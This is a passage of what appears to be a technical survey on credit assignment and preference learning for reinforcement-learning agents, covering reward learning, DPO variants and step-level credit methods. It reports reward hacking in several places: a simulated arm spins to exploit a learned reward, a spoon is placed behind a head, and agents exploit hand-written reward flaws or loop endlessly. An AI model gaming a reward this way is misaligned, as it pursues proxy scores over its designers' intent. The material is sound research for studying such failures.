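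For each task, adding varying amounts of randomness to the actions of a successful policy produced runs ranging from good to very poor. A known reward function determined which run in each pair was better. A small neural network learned a reward function from 52,326 of these comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss. One new policy then trained for a million steps on the learned reward, and another trained for as long on the true reward.

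| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward ranked unseen pairs almost perfectly, yet policies trained on it were bad. It gave these policies higher scores than the good ones, so poor optimization wasn't the cause. In the reaching task, the policy folded the arm and spun it. High angular velocity was weakly correlated with high reward in the training runs, so spinning fast enough produced a large score. In the feeding task, nearly all training runs approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, so a spoon behind the person's head scored better than one in the mouth.

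The angular velocity was a distracting feature, like printing in the repair example. When Tien and colleagues removed features like these from the network's input, performance in the reaching task improved almost in proportion to the number removed. Removing features didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading feature mattered to the task. Hiding a feature that the judge used was worse. When the reward model had no information about the food, the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the contents. It succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the reward model had full information.

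Test accuracy was a poor guide to behaviour throughout. One model with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5% that had learned from fewer comparisons. The 52,326 comparisons probably came from only 324 runs, since 324 runs form exactly that many pairs and the 1,770 test pairs were formed from 60 runs in the same way. The behaviour was therefore probably much less varied than the number of comparisons suggests.

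A trained policy also produces runs unlike those the judge compared, and the learned reward's mistakes appear in these new runs. Comparing the new runs should correct some of the mistakes. For example, a judge who prefers a successful reach to the spinning arm supplies the missing counterexample. Tien and colleagues recommend repeating comparisons in this way, though they explored it only briefly. In their test, penalizing the policy for leaving the range of the training data made performance worse. Their experiments used small networks controlling simulated robots, so the results don't show how often language-model agents fail in the same way.

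### Whether people judge by total reward

So far the judge has preferred the run with the higher total. This is reasonable when a test suite does the judging, but people often compare short segments of runs, and the sum of rewards in a segment, called its *partial return*, can be a poor description of what they value. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the second, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the car has lost nothing so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

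Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*, or how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best possible ones:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t, a_t).$$

The star means that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, instead of following its current policy. A segment's regret is zero if every decision in it was optimal, and the probability of preferring one segment to another is again a logistic function of their difference in regret. If each action has a predictable result, regret equals the value of the segment's starting state, minus its total reward, minus the value of its final state. For the car heading towards the wall, that final value is very low.

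To compare the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people recruited online to play a delivery game on a grid of 100 squares. Players gained 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, while road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the score by a point or two. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

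The average loss on held-out preferences was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, against 0.69 for guessing. This means the typical probability given to the person's actual choice was about 54%, 57% and 50%, respectively. Regret predicted the choices better than partial return, but neither predicted them well. When the difference in partial return between two segments was held fixed, people's choices still depended on the change in state value, which partial return alone can't explain.

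With roughly 18 to 90 preferences to learn from, rewards that Knox and colleagues fitted with the regret model led to near-optimal play more often than those fitted with the partial-return model. With larger sets, both models led to near-optimal play, although the regret model usually did slightly better. The partial-return model reached that level only with the help of comparisons that the researchers had collected specifically to improve it. Without them, it did worse than random play.

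### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret but the trainer assumes they judge by partial return, the loss has the same form, because both models sum one number per step. The trainer then fits an estimate of the optimal advantage $A^*$ and mistakes it for a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examine the consequences in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*.

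If the advantage estimate is perfect, using it as the reward doesn't change which policies are best. The best action in each state has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative advantage, so the highest possible total is zero, and an agent gets it by always taking the best action. Learning is also easier, because the agent finds out at once whether an action was a mistake. Further reinforcement learning is unnecessary, though, because the agent could just pick the action with the highest advantage in each state.

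This mistake would help with credit assignment, because the fitted number rates each decision on its own. An irrelevant step would get zero whenever an optimal agent could do equally well with or without it. But the judge has to know which decisions were good. In a delivery game, people have to recognize good moves, while a long software repair would require an expert who can tell that a search was a dead end before the agent knew it.

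Errors in the estimate have more serious effects when the trainer treats it as a reward. If the estimate for the best action in some states is slightly above zero, the agent may find a loop of steps that returns it to the same state with a positive total reward. It can then collect unlimited reward by repeating the loop, so it never finishes. If every loop has a negative total, the agent tries to finish even when it should carry on. Knox and colleagues fitted advantages 1,080 times across 90 small grid worlds and compared using them as a reward with using them to choose actions directly. Performance differed in 75 cases, and the sign of the best loop's total predicted which use did better in 73 of them.

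Part of the remedy is to extend finished runs with imaginary steps that earn nothing and include those steps in the compared segments. This gives the fitted numbers a common zero point. In the experiments, it moved the best action's estimate closer to zero but not all the way, so an arbitrary preference for stopping or continuing can remain. Even a small positive reward for repeating a search could keep a tool-using agent searching until the run reaches its step limit.

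### Whole runs or short segments

If a judge compares two segments of five turns instead of two runs of a hundred, fewer steps share each verdict. Skalse and colleagues' results also favour segments in principle, since noisy comparisons of segments determine the reward of every possible step. But that result requires very flexible comparisons, including whether a single step is better than no step at all. A judge can hardly answer this without considering the rest of the run if the step is a command that prints the working directory.

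Comparing segments of equal length leaves another ambiguity, because adding a constant to every step reward doesn't change the difference between their totals. Knox and colleagues describe a task in which the agent loses a point per step until it reaches a goal. If the fitted reward is two points too high per step, the agent gains a point per step instead and does best by avoiding the goal. For a coding agent, an erroneous bonus of 0.1 per turn would add 1.4 points to a 14-turn run and 5 to a 50-turn run. Comparing those two whole runs would reveal the bonus, because it would change the difference between their totals by 3.6.

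Comparing whole runs also makes the choice between regret and partial return less important. If two runs start in the same state, both finish, and actions have predictable results, the two models give identical probabilities. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, compare whole trajectories partly to reduce the damage from a wrong model of human judgement. When results are unpredictable, the models differ because a judge who goes by regret, unlike one who goes by total reward, would forgive an agent for a sound decision that turned out badly.

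It may also be possible to change the judges. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of getting people to judge by either partial return or regret in the delivery game:

- When the screen displayed the relevant quantity for each segment, people's choices moved towards the intended model. This needs the true reward, so it isn't a practical solution.
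- Teaching people to calculate the quantity also worked within the same game. Training in regret led to better learned rewards, but training in partial return led to comparatively poor ones. When people moved on to a different game, only the training in partial return still had an effect, and the researchers suspect that learning both regret and a new game tired people out.
- Changing the wording of the question shifted choices significantly in some settings only.

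The researchers also note that language model trainers had not yet widely adopted human comparisons of multi-turn interactions. Most evidence on how people judge sequences of decisions comes from grid games, whose rules people can learn in a few minutes.

### Adding information about the split

Since the comparisons don't determine how reward is divided among steps, some methods use other information as well. The paper by Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill starts with a hand-written reward function. When this function ranks two runs in the wrong order, raising the preferred run's total or lowering the other's by the same amount reduces the Bradley-Terry loss equally. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, adds a penalty for changing the preferred run's reward, so the correction falls mostly on the other run. This suits the common case in which a hand-written reward gives too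 much for some undesirable behaviour. On a set of tasks where agents exploit such flaws, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. It still relies on variety among the runs to identify which steps of the bad run to penalize.

Hindsight PRIOR, which Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, propose, makes a direct guess about which steps mattered. A transformer learns to predict the next state from everything before it. Its attention weights show how strongly it draws on each earlier step, and the method takes the average weight $\alpha_t$ as the importance of step $t$. It then multiplies this by the run's predicted total to get a target for each step reward, and adds the squared error to the Bradley-Terry loss:

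$$L = L_{\text{BT}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(\hat r_t - \alpha_t \hat R(\tau)\big)^2.$$

Verma and Metcalf tested Hindsight PRIOR on simulated robots with artificial judges. Its normalized success rate on robot-arm tasks was 0.66, against 0.56 for PEBBLE, the method it extends. On locomotion tasks, its normalized return was 0.59, against 0.48 for PEBBLE. Dividing the total equally among the steps did only about as well as PEBBLE on the one task used for that comparison, so the attention weights seem to carry useful information. On the same task, Hindsight PRIOR with 20% of its labels wrong beat PEBBLE with perfect labels. Lengthening the segments from 50 steps to 200 didn't harm its performance.

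The assumption that a step is important if it helps predict what comes next is weaker for tool-using agents. Opening a long file strongly affects the rest of the record, even if the file is unrelated to the bug. Attention weights also can't be negative, so every target in a run has the same sign as the run's predicted total. A mistake in a run with a positive predicted total therefore gets a positive target, and only the comparisons can correct it. The comparisons are needed even apart from this problem, since the agent learned nothing when Verma and Metcalf made $\lambda$ so large that the comparisons had almost no influence.

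RED, short for reward redistribution, uses a reward model that has already learned to score complete answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply that model to every unfinished version of an answer and give each token the change in score that it causes:

$$\tilde r_t = \hat R(x, y_{\le t}) - \hat R(x, y_{\le t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{\le t}$ the answer up to token $t$. When these rewards are added up, all the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the score of the full answer minus the score of the prompt alone. This is potential shaping with the score of the unfinished answer as the potential, so the best policy doesn't change. It costs little, because the reward model needs no further training.

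In question-answering tests with three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, RED improved on ordinary training in reward-model scores and GPT-4 evaluations. Another method, which divided the reward according to the reward model's attention weights, did worse than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with the reward undivided. This suggests that attention isn't a reliable measure of importance in general, even though it helped with the simulated robots.

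RED's division is only as good as its scores for unfinished answers. The Bradley-Terry loss trained only the scores of complete answers, so the score halfway through one depends on how the network generalizes. The division may also have less effect than it appears to. If a trainer credits every token with the sum of all the rewards in the answer, the differences between successive scores cancel and the division has no effect. If the trainer credits each token with the sum from that point onward, the score of the preceding text acts only as a baseline. A later section covers models trained specifically to predict success from unfinished runs.

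### Ranking whole tool-use runs

All of these methods need a judge or a reward model that can rank whole runs correctly. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built Plan-RewardBench in *Aligning Agents via Planning* to test this ability on runs by agents that use tools. Each item contains a task, a set of tools, and two complete runs, one better than the other. The tasks involve refusing unsafe requests, handling irrelevant or unavailable tools, carrying out complex plans, and recovering from errors.

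About 70% of the runs came from agents that attempted the tasks normally. The rest contain deliberate faults, some of which the researchers produced by making small edits to good runs, so that length or style wouldn't reveal which run was better. Three language models scored each run from 1 to 5, and a further model checked each pair. In an audit of 291 pairs, two people independently chose the better run. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.71 for complex plans to 0.86 for unsafe requests. This shows that people can make such judgements consistently, but it doesn't measure how well they agree with the models' labels.

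Wang and colleagues tested reward models that score each run separately, reward models that compare two runs, and general language models acting as judges. All three kinds had substantial difficulty, and performance fell sharply on long runs. The benchmark's runs average 10.6 turns, with a maximum of 64, so many are much shorter than the 40 to 70 turns typical of coding agents on SWE-Bench.

The benchmark also includes runs that lose mainly because they contain redundant calls or fail to reuse information the agent already had. A reward model trained on such comparisons could learn to penalize harmless repetition, which a pass-or-fail score does not penalize. But ranking such a pair correctly only identifies the worse run, and the Bradley-Terry loss lowers the reward of every step that appears only in that run, including any useful ones.

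## Training an agent directly on preferred and rejected trajectories

Using a reward model fitted to comparisons to train an agent takes a second stage, reinforcement learning. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, skips that stage by applying the Bradley-Terry loss to the agent model's own probabilities. Training an agent this way requires pairs of runs on the same task, one preferred and one rejected, such as a repair that passed the tests and one that failed them.

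### From step rewards to probabilities

DPO compares the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the agent from before training. The trainer wants a high average score but charges the agent for drifting away from the reference, at a price $\beta$. If tools respond predictably, the best policy on these terms gives each run the probability

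$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)/\beta},$$

where the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities of all possible runs at the task add up to one. Solving for the score gives

$$R(\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} + \beta \log Z.$$

Two runs at the same task share the same $Z$, so it drops out of the difference between their scores. As in the policy gradient, the logarithm splits a run's probability into a sum over turns, and the tools' probabilities drop out. Each turn therefore contributes a scaled log-ratio, which takes the place of the fitted step reward:

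$$\hat r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The loss is again $-\log P$, where $P$ is the logistic function of the preferred run's total minus the rejected run's total.

The sum covers only what the agent wrote. Including tool output would also train the agent to predict what its tools will print. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared training with and without the tool output on four models that solved mathematics problems with Python. Excluding it raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.5 points on each of two benchmarks.

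### Printing the directory again

For one pair, gradient descent changes the parameters in the direction

$$\beta(1-P)\Big[\sum_{t \in \tau^+} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \sum_{t \in \tau^-} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Trajectory-level credit gives every step of the preferred run the same positive weight and every step of the rejected run the same negative weight.

In the repair example, suppose we pair run 1, which printed and picked the right file, with run 2, which did neither. If the agent prints with probability $p$, run 1 raises the log-odds of printing in proportion to $1-p$ and run 2 raises them in proportion to $p$, which add up to 1 whatever $p$ is. If the agent was equally likely to pick the right file in both runs, the sum for that choice is also 1, so training on this pair reinforces printing exactly as much as the choice that fixed the bug.

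GRPO would make the same mistake with these two runs, but each later batch would contain new runs, so the errors would cancel over many batches. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so a second pass repeats the same coincidences, and only another pair in the set can correct them, such as one in which run 4 beats run 3. Where such pairs exist, DPO has an advantage over GRPO. The combined loss for the two comparisons is lowest when printing is as likely as it was under the reference model, so training returns the probability of printing to its starting value instead of letting it drift.

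The source of the pairs matters a great deal. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) introduced Exploration-Based Trajectory Optimization (ETO), an early use of DPO on whole agent runs. ETO first trains the agent to imitate expert runs. The agent then attempts each training task once, and ETO pairs the agent's run with the expert's if their scores differ. After DPO training on these pairs, the cycle can start again with new attempts. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, ETO raised the average score on WebShop from 63.1 to 67.4. On unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school experiments, it raised the average from 53.0 to 65.0.

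The preferred run in these pairs is usually the expert's, so training favors the expert's habits even when they don't affect success. Suppose experts print the working directory in 80% of their runs and the agent does so in 20%. Printing then appears more often in the preferred runs even if it has no effect on success, and collecting more pairs doesn't correct this. Training the agent to imitate the experts first narrows the difference in habits but may not eliminate it.

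Xiong and colleagues took both the preferred and the rejected run from the agent itself, so a harmless habit should be about equally common in each. In each of three rounds, they sampled 30 attempts per problem, 20 from the latest model and 10 from the one before, and paired a random success with a random failure. For one 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 77.5% to 81.5%, 82.5% and 83.9% over the three rounds. When they kept the reference model fixed instead of updating it to the latest model each round, final accuracy was 79.9%.

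*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) explains why the probability of preferred steps often falls during DPO, even though the loss pushes it up. The log-ratio of the trained policy to the reference, averaged over the reference's own outputs, is zero when the two policies are identical and negative otherwise. Trainers commonly prepare the reference by imitating the preferred runs, so those runs resemble its outputs and must lose probability on average. The loss still falls if the rejected runs lose more probability.

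Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, object that trajectory-level DPO supervises every action equally, regardless of what it contributed. Their method matches each step of the preferred run with a similar step of the rejected run and applies a separate logistic loss to each match, but the labels still come from the outcomes of whole runs. Because the losses are separate, learning the choice of file that led to success no longer lowers the loss on the other steps, so a step that merely accompanied success keeps being rewarded.

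### Runs of unequal length

DPO's original derivation covers a single answer to a prompt. If we apply its formula to one turn at a time, each state $s_t$ has its own normalizing constant $Z(s_t)$. Two runs pass through different states, so these constants don't obviously cancel.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, tried to remove them with a loss called DMPO. Instead of penalizing changes in the agent's choices within each state, they penalize changes in how often it reaches each combination of state and action. This gives one constant $Z$ for all combinations. But a run of $T$ steps then contains $T$ copies of $\log Z$, so unequal runs still leave a remainder. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each run's discounted total by its discounted length, which leaves one copy per run. In the resulting loss, the log-ratio at step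 $t$ (counting from 0) has the weight

$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^t(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T},$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. Early steps weigh more because they influence how often the agent reaches every later state.

These weights depend only on a step's position. If a run lists the directory, reads the test, prints the working directory and picks a file, the weights at $\gamma = 0.5$ are 1, 0.47, 0.20 and 0.07, so printing the working directory counts about three times as much as picking the file. A low $\gamma$ can still be useful when rejected runs end in long stretches of repeated or meaningless text, because it gives those stretches little weight. In experiments with such runs, DPO's results deteriorated quickly as the rejected runs grew longer, while DMPO's held up. With cleaner data, DMPO and ETO scored nearly the same on WebShop, at 0.701 and 0.698.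 Shi and colleagues describe their loss as a good approximation, since no loss can rigorously optimize the objective in every changing environment.

Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) object in *SDPO* that DMPO's derivation applies the discount twice, once in measuring how often the agent reaches a state and again in adding up the rewards. They also object that it divides by length without showing why a judge who compares total rewards should be modelled as comparing averages.

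Their alternative, Segment-Level Direct Preference Optimization, compares segments of equal length so the copies of $\log Z$ cancel. Ma and colleagues tested it on SOTOPIA, a benchmark of simulated social conversations in which a judge rates the agent's success at its goal from 0 to 10. GPT-4o finds the turn where a poor conversation went wrong, and the agent replays the conversation from there five times. If the best replay beats the original, GPT-4o selects the segment responsible for the improvement, and the method pairs it with a segment of the same length from the original.

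| Method | Goal score against itself | Goal score against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.81 | 7.53 |
| DPO on a single turn | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| ETO | 8.29 | 8.02 |
| DMPO | 8.28 | 8.00 |
| SDPO | 8.56 | 8.13 |

These scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model come from a single test run. ETO and DMPO trained on the same pairs and scored almost the same, so DMPO's length normalization made no visible difference here. SDPO's lead may come more from its pairs than from its loss. The two conversations in each SDPO pair are identical up to the mistake, so earlier irrelevant steps get no credit.

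SDPO's loss doesn't follow from its premises. The measure it borrows from DMPO includes all the choices that led to a state, so the turns of a three-turn segment should have weights of 3, 2 and 1, but SDPO weights them equally. Ma and colleagues report that training collapsed when the rejected segment was two turns longer than the preferred one, which they take as support for equal lengths. But training on the whole remainder of each trajectory worked reasonably well even though the lengths differed, with a goal score of 8.19, so the constant left in the loss when lengths differ is not an obvious explanation for the collapse.

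Rafailov and colleagues had shown that, with predictable responses, neither equal lengths nor normalization is necessary. The constants seem not to cancel only if the formula for a turn considers nothing but that turn's immediate reward. The best policy also considers the future. Let

$$V(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{R/\beta} \mid s\big]$$

be the value of state $s$ when the only reward comes at the end, averaged over the ways the reference policy might continue. (This differs from the plain average return used so far.) At the optimum,

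$$\hat r_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is any reward received at step $t$. This is potential shaping with $V$ as the potential, so only $V(s_0)$ remains in the total. Both runs share it, and their lengths don't matter. ETO's plain sum was therefore sound for whole runs with predictable tools. SDPO's segments can stop before the end of the conversation, where the final values needn't cancel.

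Unequal lengths can still cause problems in training, especially if they always differ in the same direction. In *DiaTool-DPO*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) train assistants to ask for missing information before calling a tool, and to refuse if no suitable tool exists. The preferred conversation is longer than the rejected one in their data on asking (an average of 4.11 turns against 2.80) and shorter in their data on refusing (one turn against an average of 2.33). They argue that the longer conversation accumulates a larger total. A preference for asking then looks settled too early, which shrinks the factor $1-P$ and therefore the update.

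DiaTool-DPO starts from position weights like DMPO's but divides them by their sum, so that each run has a total weight of one, whereas DMPO's weights add up to more for longer runs. It also subtracts a fixed margin from the difference between the two runs' totals, so that the preferred run has to lead by more before the updates shrink. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy in asking for missing information rose from 0.639 before this training to 0.806 with plain DPO and 0.917 with the full method. Accuracy in refusing rose from 0.826 to 0.870 and 0.913, respectively. The scores come from one run and look like fractions of 36 and 23 test items, so the last gain in refusing is probably a single item.

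When Jung and colleagues trained the model by imitation, using only the preferred conversations, its tool-calling accuracy fell from 0.843 to 0.457, while plain DPO kept it at 0.857. In some of the pairs used for DPO, the rejected assistant asked needless questions. These pairs showed the model when not to ask, which good examples alone could not do.

### When the split is unique

A model trained with DPO supplies step rewards without further work, since anyone with both sets of probabilities can compute $\hat r_t$ for each step. Potential shaping left the split of a fitted reward between steps undetermined. Log-ratios have less freedom, since the probabilities in each state must add up to one:

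$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\hat r(s,a)/\beta} = 1.$$

The earlier example added 5 to the reward for printing and subtracted 5 at the next step. If the reference policy prints half the time and $\beta = 1$, a reward of 5 would require printing to have a probability of $0.5\,e^5 \approx 74$, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

The general argument works backwards from the end of a run. Suppose we shift the reward by a potential $\Phi(s)$ that is zero once the run is finished. At the last choice, this multiplies the probability of every action by $e^{-\Phi(s)/\beta}$, so the probabilities still add up to one only if $\Phi(s) = 0$. The potential is therefore zero at every last choice, and the same argument then applies to each earlier step, back to the start. Equivalently, a probability distribution over complete runs determines the probability of every step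 given what came before it.

So the requirement removes the freedom entirely when four conditions hold:

- The tools respond predictably.
- The compared runs start in the same state and continue to the end.
- The comparisons determine the differences in total score among all the runs that the reference could produce.
- Training reaches the exact minimum of the loss.

Under these conditions, the split is also sensible. Suppose the reference policy picks the right file half the time. At $\beta = 1$, the value is 0.62 both before and after printing, so printing gets a reward of zero. Picking the right file gets $1 - 0.62 = 0.38$, and picking the wrong one gets −0.62. At $\beta = 10$, the two rewards are 0.49 and −0.51, close to the ordinary advantages of ±0.5. At $\beta = 0.1$, the setting Song and colleagues used for WebShop, they are 0.07 and −0.93, so nearly all the signal comes from the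 penalty for picking the wrong file. In every case, the rewards measure how a step changes the prospects of the *reference* policy, so they may be out of date once the agent has improved.

The third condition fails in almost any real training set. Ignoring the shared steps, the repair example has four possible runs and three unknown probabilities: printing, picking the right file after printing, and picking it without printing. The four totals give three independent differences, just enough to determine these probabilities. Without run 3 there are only two equations for the three unknowns, so the division of credit between printing and picking the file is again undetermined. An agent that takes a hundred turns has far more possible runs than any training set contains, and most states in the data occur only once. The requirement that probabilities in each state add up to one then restricts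 very little, because a step can gain probability taken from commands that no run in the data tried.

The condition also requires a judge whose error rate depends on the gap between two runs' total rewards. A test suite doesn't meet this requirement, because it always prefers the repair that passes. Training can then always lower the loss a little further by widening the gap, so the size of the step rewards depends on when training stops.

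Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the training data determine how close the learned advantages come to the true ones. Their evidence that DPO finds the right tokens is a set of examples. In one, they took a correct summary of a job-offer post and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The log-ratios of a 2.8-billion-parameter model singled out both errors and were nearly unchanged for the other words. They call this an encouraging early sign and recommend larger studies.

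### When tools are unpredictable

Running the same Python code in the same state normally gives the same output, but a search engine or a human user may respond differently each time. Xiong and colleagues show what is then missing from the sum. With a reward only at the end, the score of a run is

$$R(\tau) = V(s_0) + \sum_t \hat r_t + \sum_t \big(V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t]\big).$$

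The last sum measures luck, or how much better the tools' responses turned out than the agent could have expected. (Here $V$ also averages over the tools' possible responses.) The plain loss leaves this term out.

Suppose two runs send the same search query. One gets a page with the answer and succeeds, while the other gets an irrelevant page and fails. If almost anything the agent does after the good page leads to success, and almost anything it does after the bad page leads to failure, the search results caused the difference and the correct reward for every step is near zero. But the loss pushes the successful run's total reward above the failed run's. Both runs contain the query, so changing its reward can't separate the totals. Training can lower the loss only by crediting whatever the agent wrote after the good page and penalizing whatever it wrote after the bad one.

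Xiong and colleagues conclude that the DPO loss is biased when the environment can respond differently to the same action, and that it cannot lead to the best policy in those cases. This applies to SOTOPIA, where the agent's conversation partner is another language model whose replies vary. Xiong and colleagues suggest training a separate value model and adjusting the comparison between trajectories for luck, but they leave this to future work. The change would bring back much of the complexity that DPO was meant to avoid.

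### iStar

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses trajectory-level DPO to train a process reward model, which scores individual steps, instead of the agent. The method, iStar, alternates between training this reward model $\pi_\phi$, which is also a language model, and training the agent $\pi_\theta$. Each round has four stages.

1. The agent attempts each task several times, and a verifier or another model scores the runs.
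2. The trainer pairs better runs with worse ones and updates $\pi_\phi$ with the trajectory-level DPO loss. The reference is the agent as it was when it produced the runs, $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
3. Each step receives the reward
$$\hat r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$
4. The trainer standardizes the outcome rewards over the group's runs to get $A^E$, as in GRPO, and the step rewards over all steps in the group to get $A^S$. The agent then trains on
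$$A_t = A^E + \alpha A^S_t,$$
where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the step rewards.

This gives $\pi_\phi$ fresh runs in every round, unlike a fixed set of pairs, and both runs in a pair come from the same agent. Chance differences between preferred and rejected runs can therefore average out over the rounds, and the differences can't come from an expert's habits.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on WebShop and on VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. The table shows success rates for 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, with the spread over three seeds. RLOO, a relative of GRPO, compares each run with the mean of the others. GiGPO, which a later section covers, compares actions taken from identical states.

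| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 77.4 ± 1.1% | 86.3 ± 0.6% |
| GRPO | 80.1 ± 1.7% | 85.6 ± 2.8% |
| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9% | 85.9 ± 2.6% |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8% | 91.7 ± 1.2% |

The most direct comparison is with RLOO, which iStar builds on here. iStar scores 9.1 points higher on WebShop, a gain well outside the spread across seeds. Its 2.4-point lead over GiGPO is smaller than either method's spread, so three seeds aren't enough to establish which is better on WebShop. iStar's lead over GiGPO is clearer on VisualSokoban.

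In single-seed tests on WebShop, the success rate was 76.6% with RLOO and 89.1% with iStar. It was 81.3% when the trainer added iStar's step rewards to the outcome reward before computing advantages, and 82.0% when iStar rewarded single tokens instead of whole steps. Less than half of the improvement over RLOO remained without a separate step-level advantage.

In difficult SOTOPIA conversations, a Llama model's goal score rose from 7.92 to 8.06 on a 10-point scale when it talked with itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked with GPT-4o. These gains are reported as "14%" and "48%", but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%.

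Liu and colleagues also claim that their training objective is guaranteed to produce a step-wise reward function. Their proof writes the log-ratio of a run as the sum of the log-ratios of its steps and substitutes this into the Bradley-Terry model, which gives a model of preferences in which each run's total is a sum of step rewards. The proof is correct, but it would also hold for a $\pi_\phi$ that gave all the credit for a success to the step that printed the working directory. It shows that the step rewards add up to totals that can fit the preferences. To show that the credit is divided correctly among the steps, one would need to establish the four conditions above, which the proof doesn't do, or test directly whether highly rewarded steps raise the chance of success.

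Even if $\pi_\phi$ split the reward perfectly and gave an irrelevant step such as printing zero, printing in a successful run would still receive $A^E$ in full, so the noise from whole-run credit would remain. The second term pulls the agent towards $\pi_\phi$. Before standardization, its expected effect in each state is to move the agent's choices in the direction that most quickly reduces their divergence from those of $\pi_\phi$. The agent therefore adopts whatever $\pi_\phi$ has learned about the steps, including any preference for habits that accompany success without causing it.

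## Credit from changes in predicted success

At its optimum, DPO gives each step a reward equal to the change in the value of the agent's position. A trainer can also estimate that change directly, by predicting the outcome before and after each step and crediting the step with the difference. With a reward only at the end of the run,

$$c_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $V$ is the predicted chance of success, and the actual result $R$ takes the place of the last prediction. When we add up the credits of a run, the predictions along the way cancel, as the potentials do in potential shaping, so the sum *telescopes*:

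$$\sum_t c_t = R - V(s_0).$$

The credits for the steps in a run add up to the final result minus the first prediction, however long the run is. A step that leaves the prediction unchanged gets zero credit.

### Run 1, step by step

In run 1 of the repair example, the agent printed the working directory, picked the right file and succeeded. The table gives the run's credits under two predictors. The exact predictor uses the assumption that the agent picks the right file half the time. The flawed one uses invented probabilities.

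| Step | Exact prediction afterwards | Credit | Flawed prediction afterwards (invented) | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of run | 0.50 | | 0.40 | |
| Lists the directory | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| Reads the failing test | 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 | +0.15 |
| Prints the working directory | 0.50 | 0 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Picks the right file; tests pass | 1.00 | +0.50 | 1.00 | +0.30 |
| Total | | +0.50 | | +0.60 |

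With exact predictions, the choice of file gets all the credit. In run 3, where the agent printed and then picked the wrong file, printing gets zero credit again and picking the wrong file gets −0.50, so printing adds no noise.

Reading the failing test also gets zero credit, because the agent always reads it and the starting prediction already includes its effect. If the agent sometimes skipped this step and failed more often when it did, the starting prediction would be lower and reading the test would earn positive credit.

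The flawed predictor is 0.10 too high before the agent prints and 0.20 too high afterwards, so printing gets 0.10 too much credit and the choice of file gets 0.20 too little. An error in any prediction along the way shifts credit between the steps before and after it. This is potential shaping again, with the prediction error as the potential, so checking the totals won't reveal it.

When tools are unpredictable, an action's credit depends partly on luck in the tool's response, even if the predictions of success are exact. Averaged over many runs, the credit equals the action's advantage.

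### RUDDER

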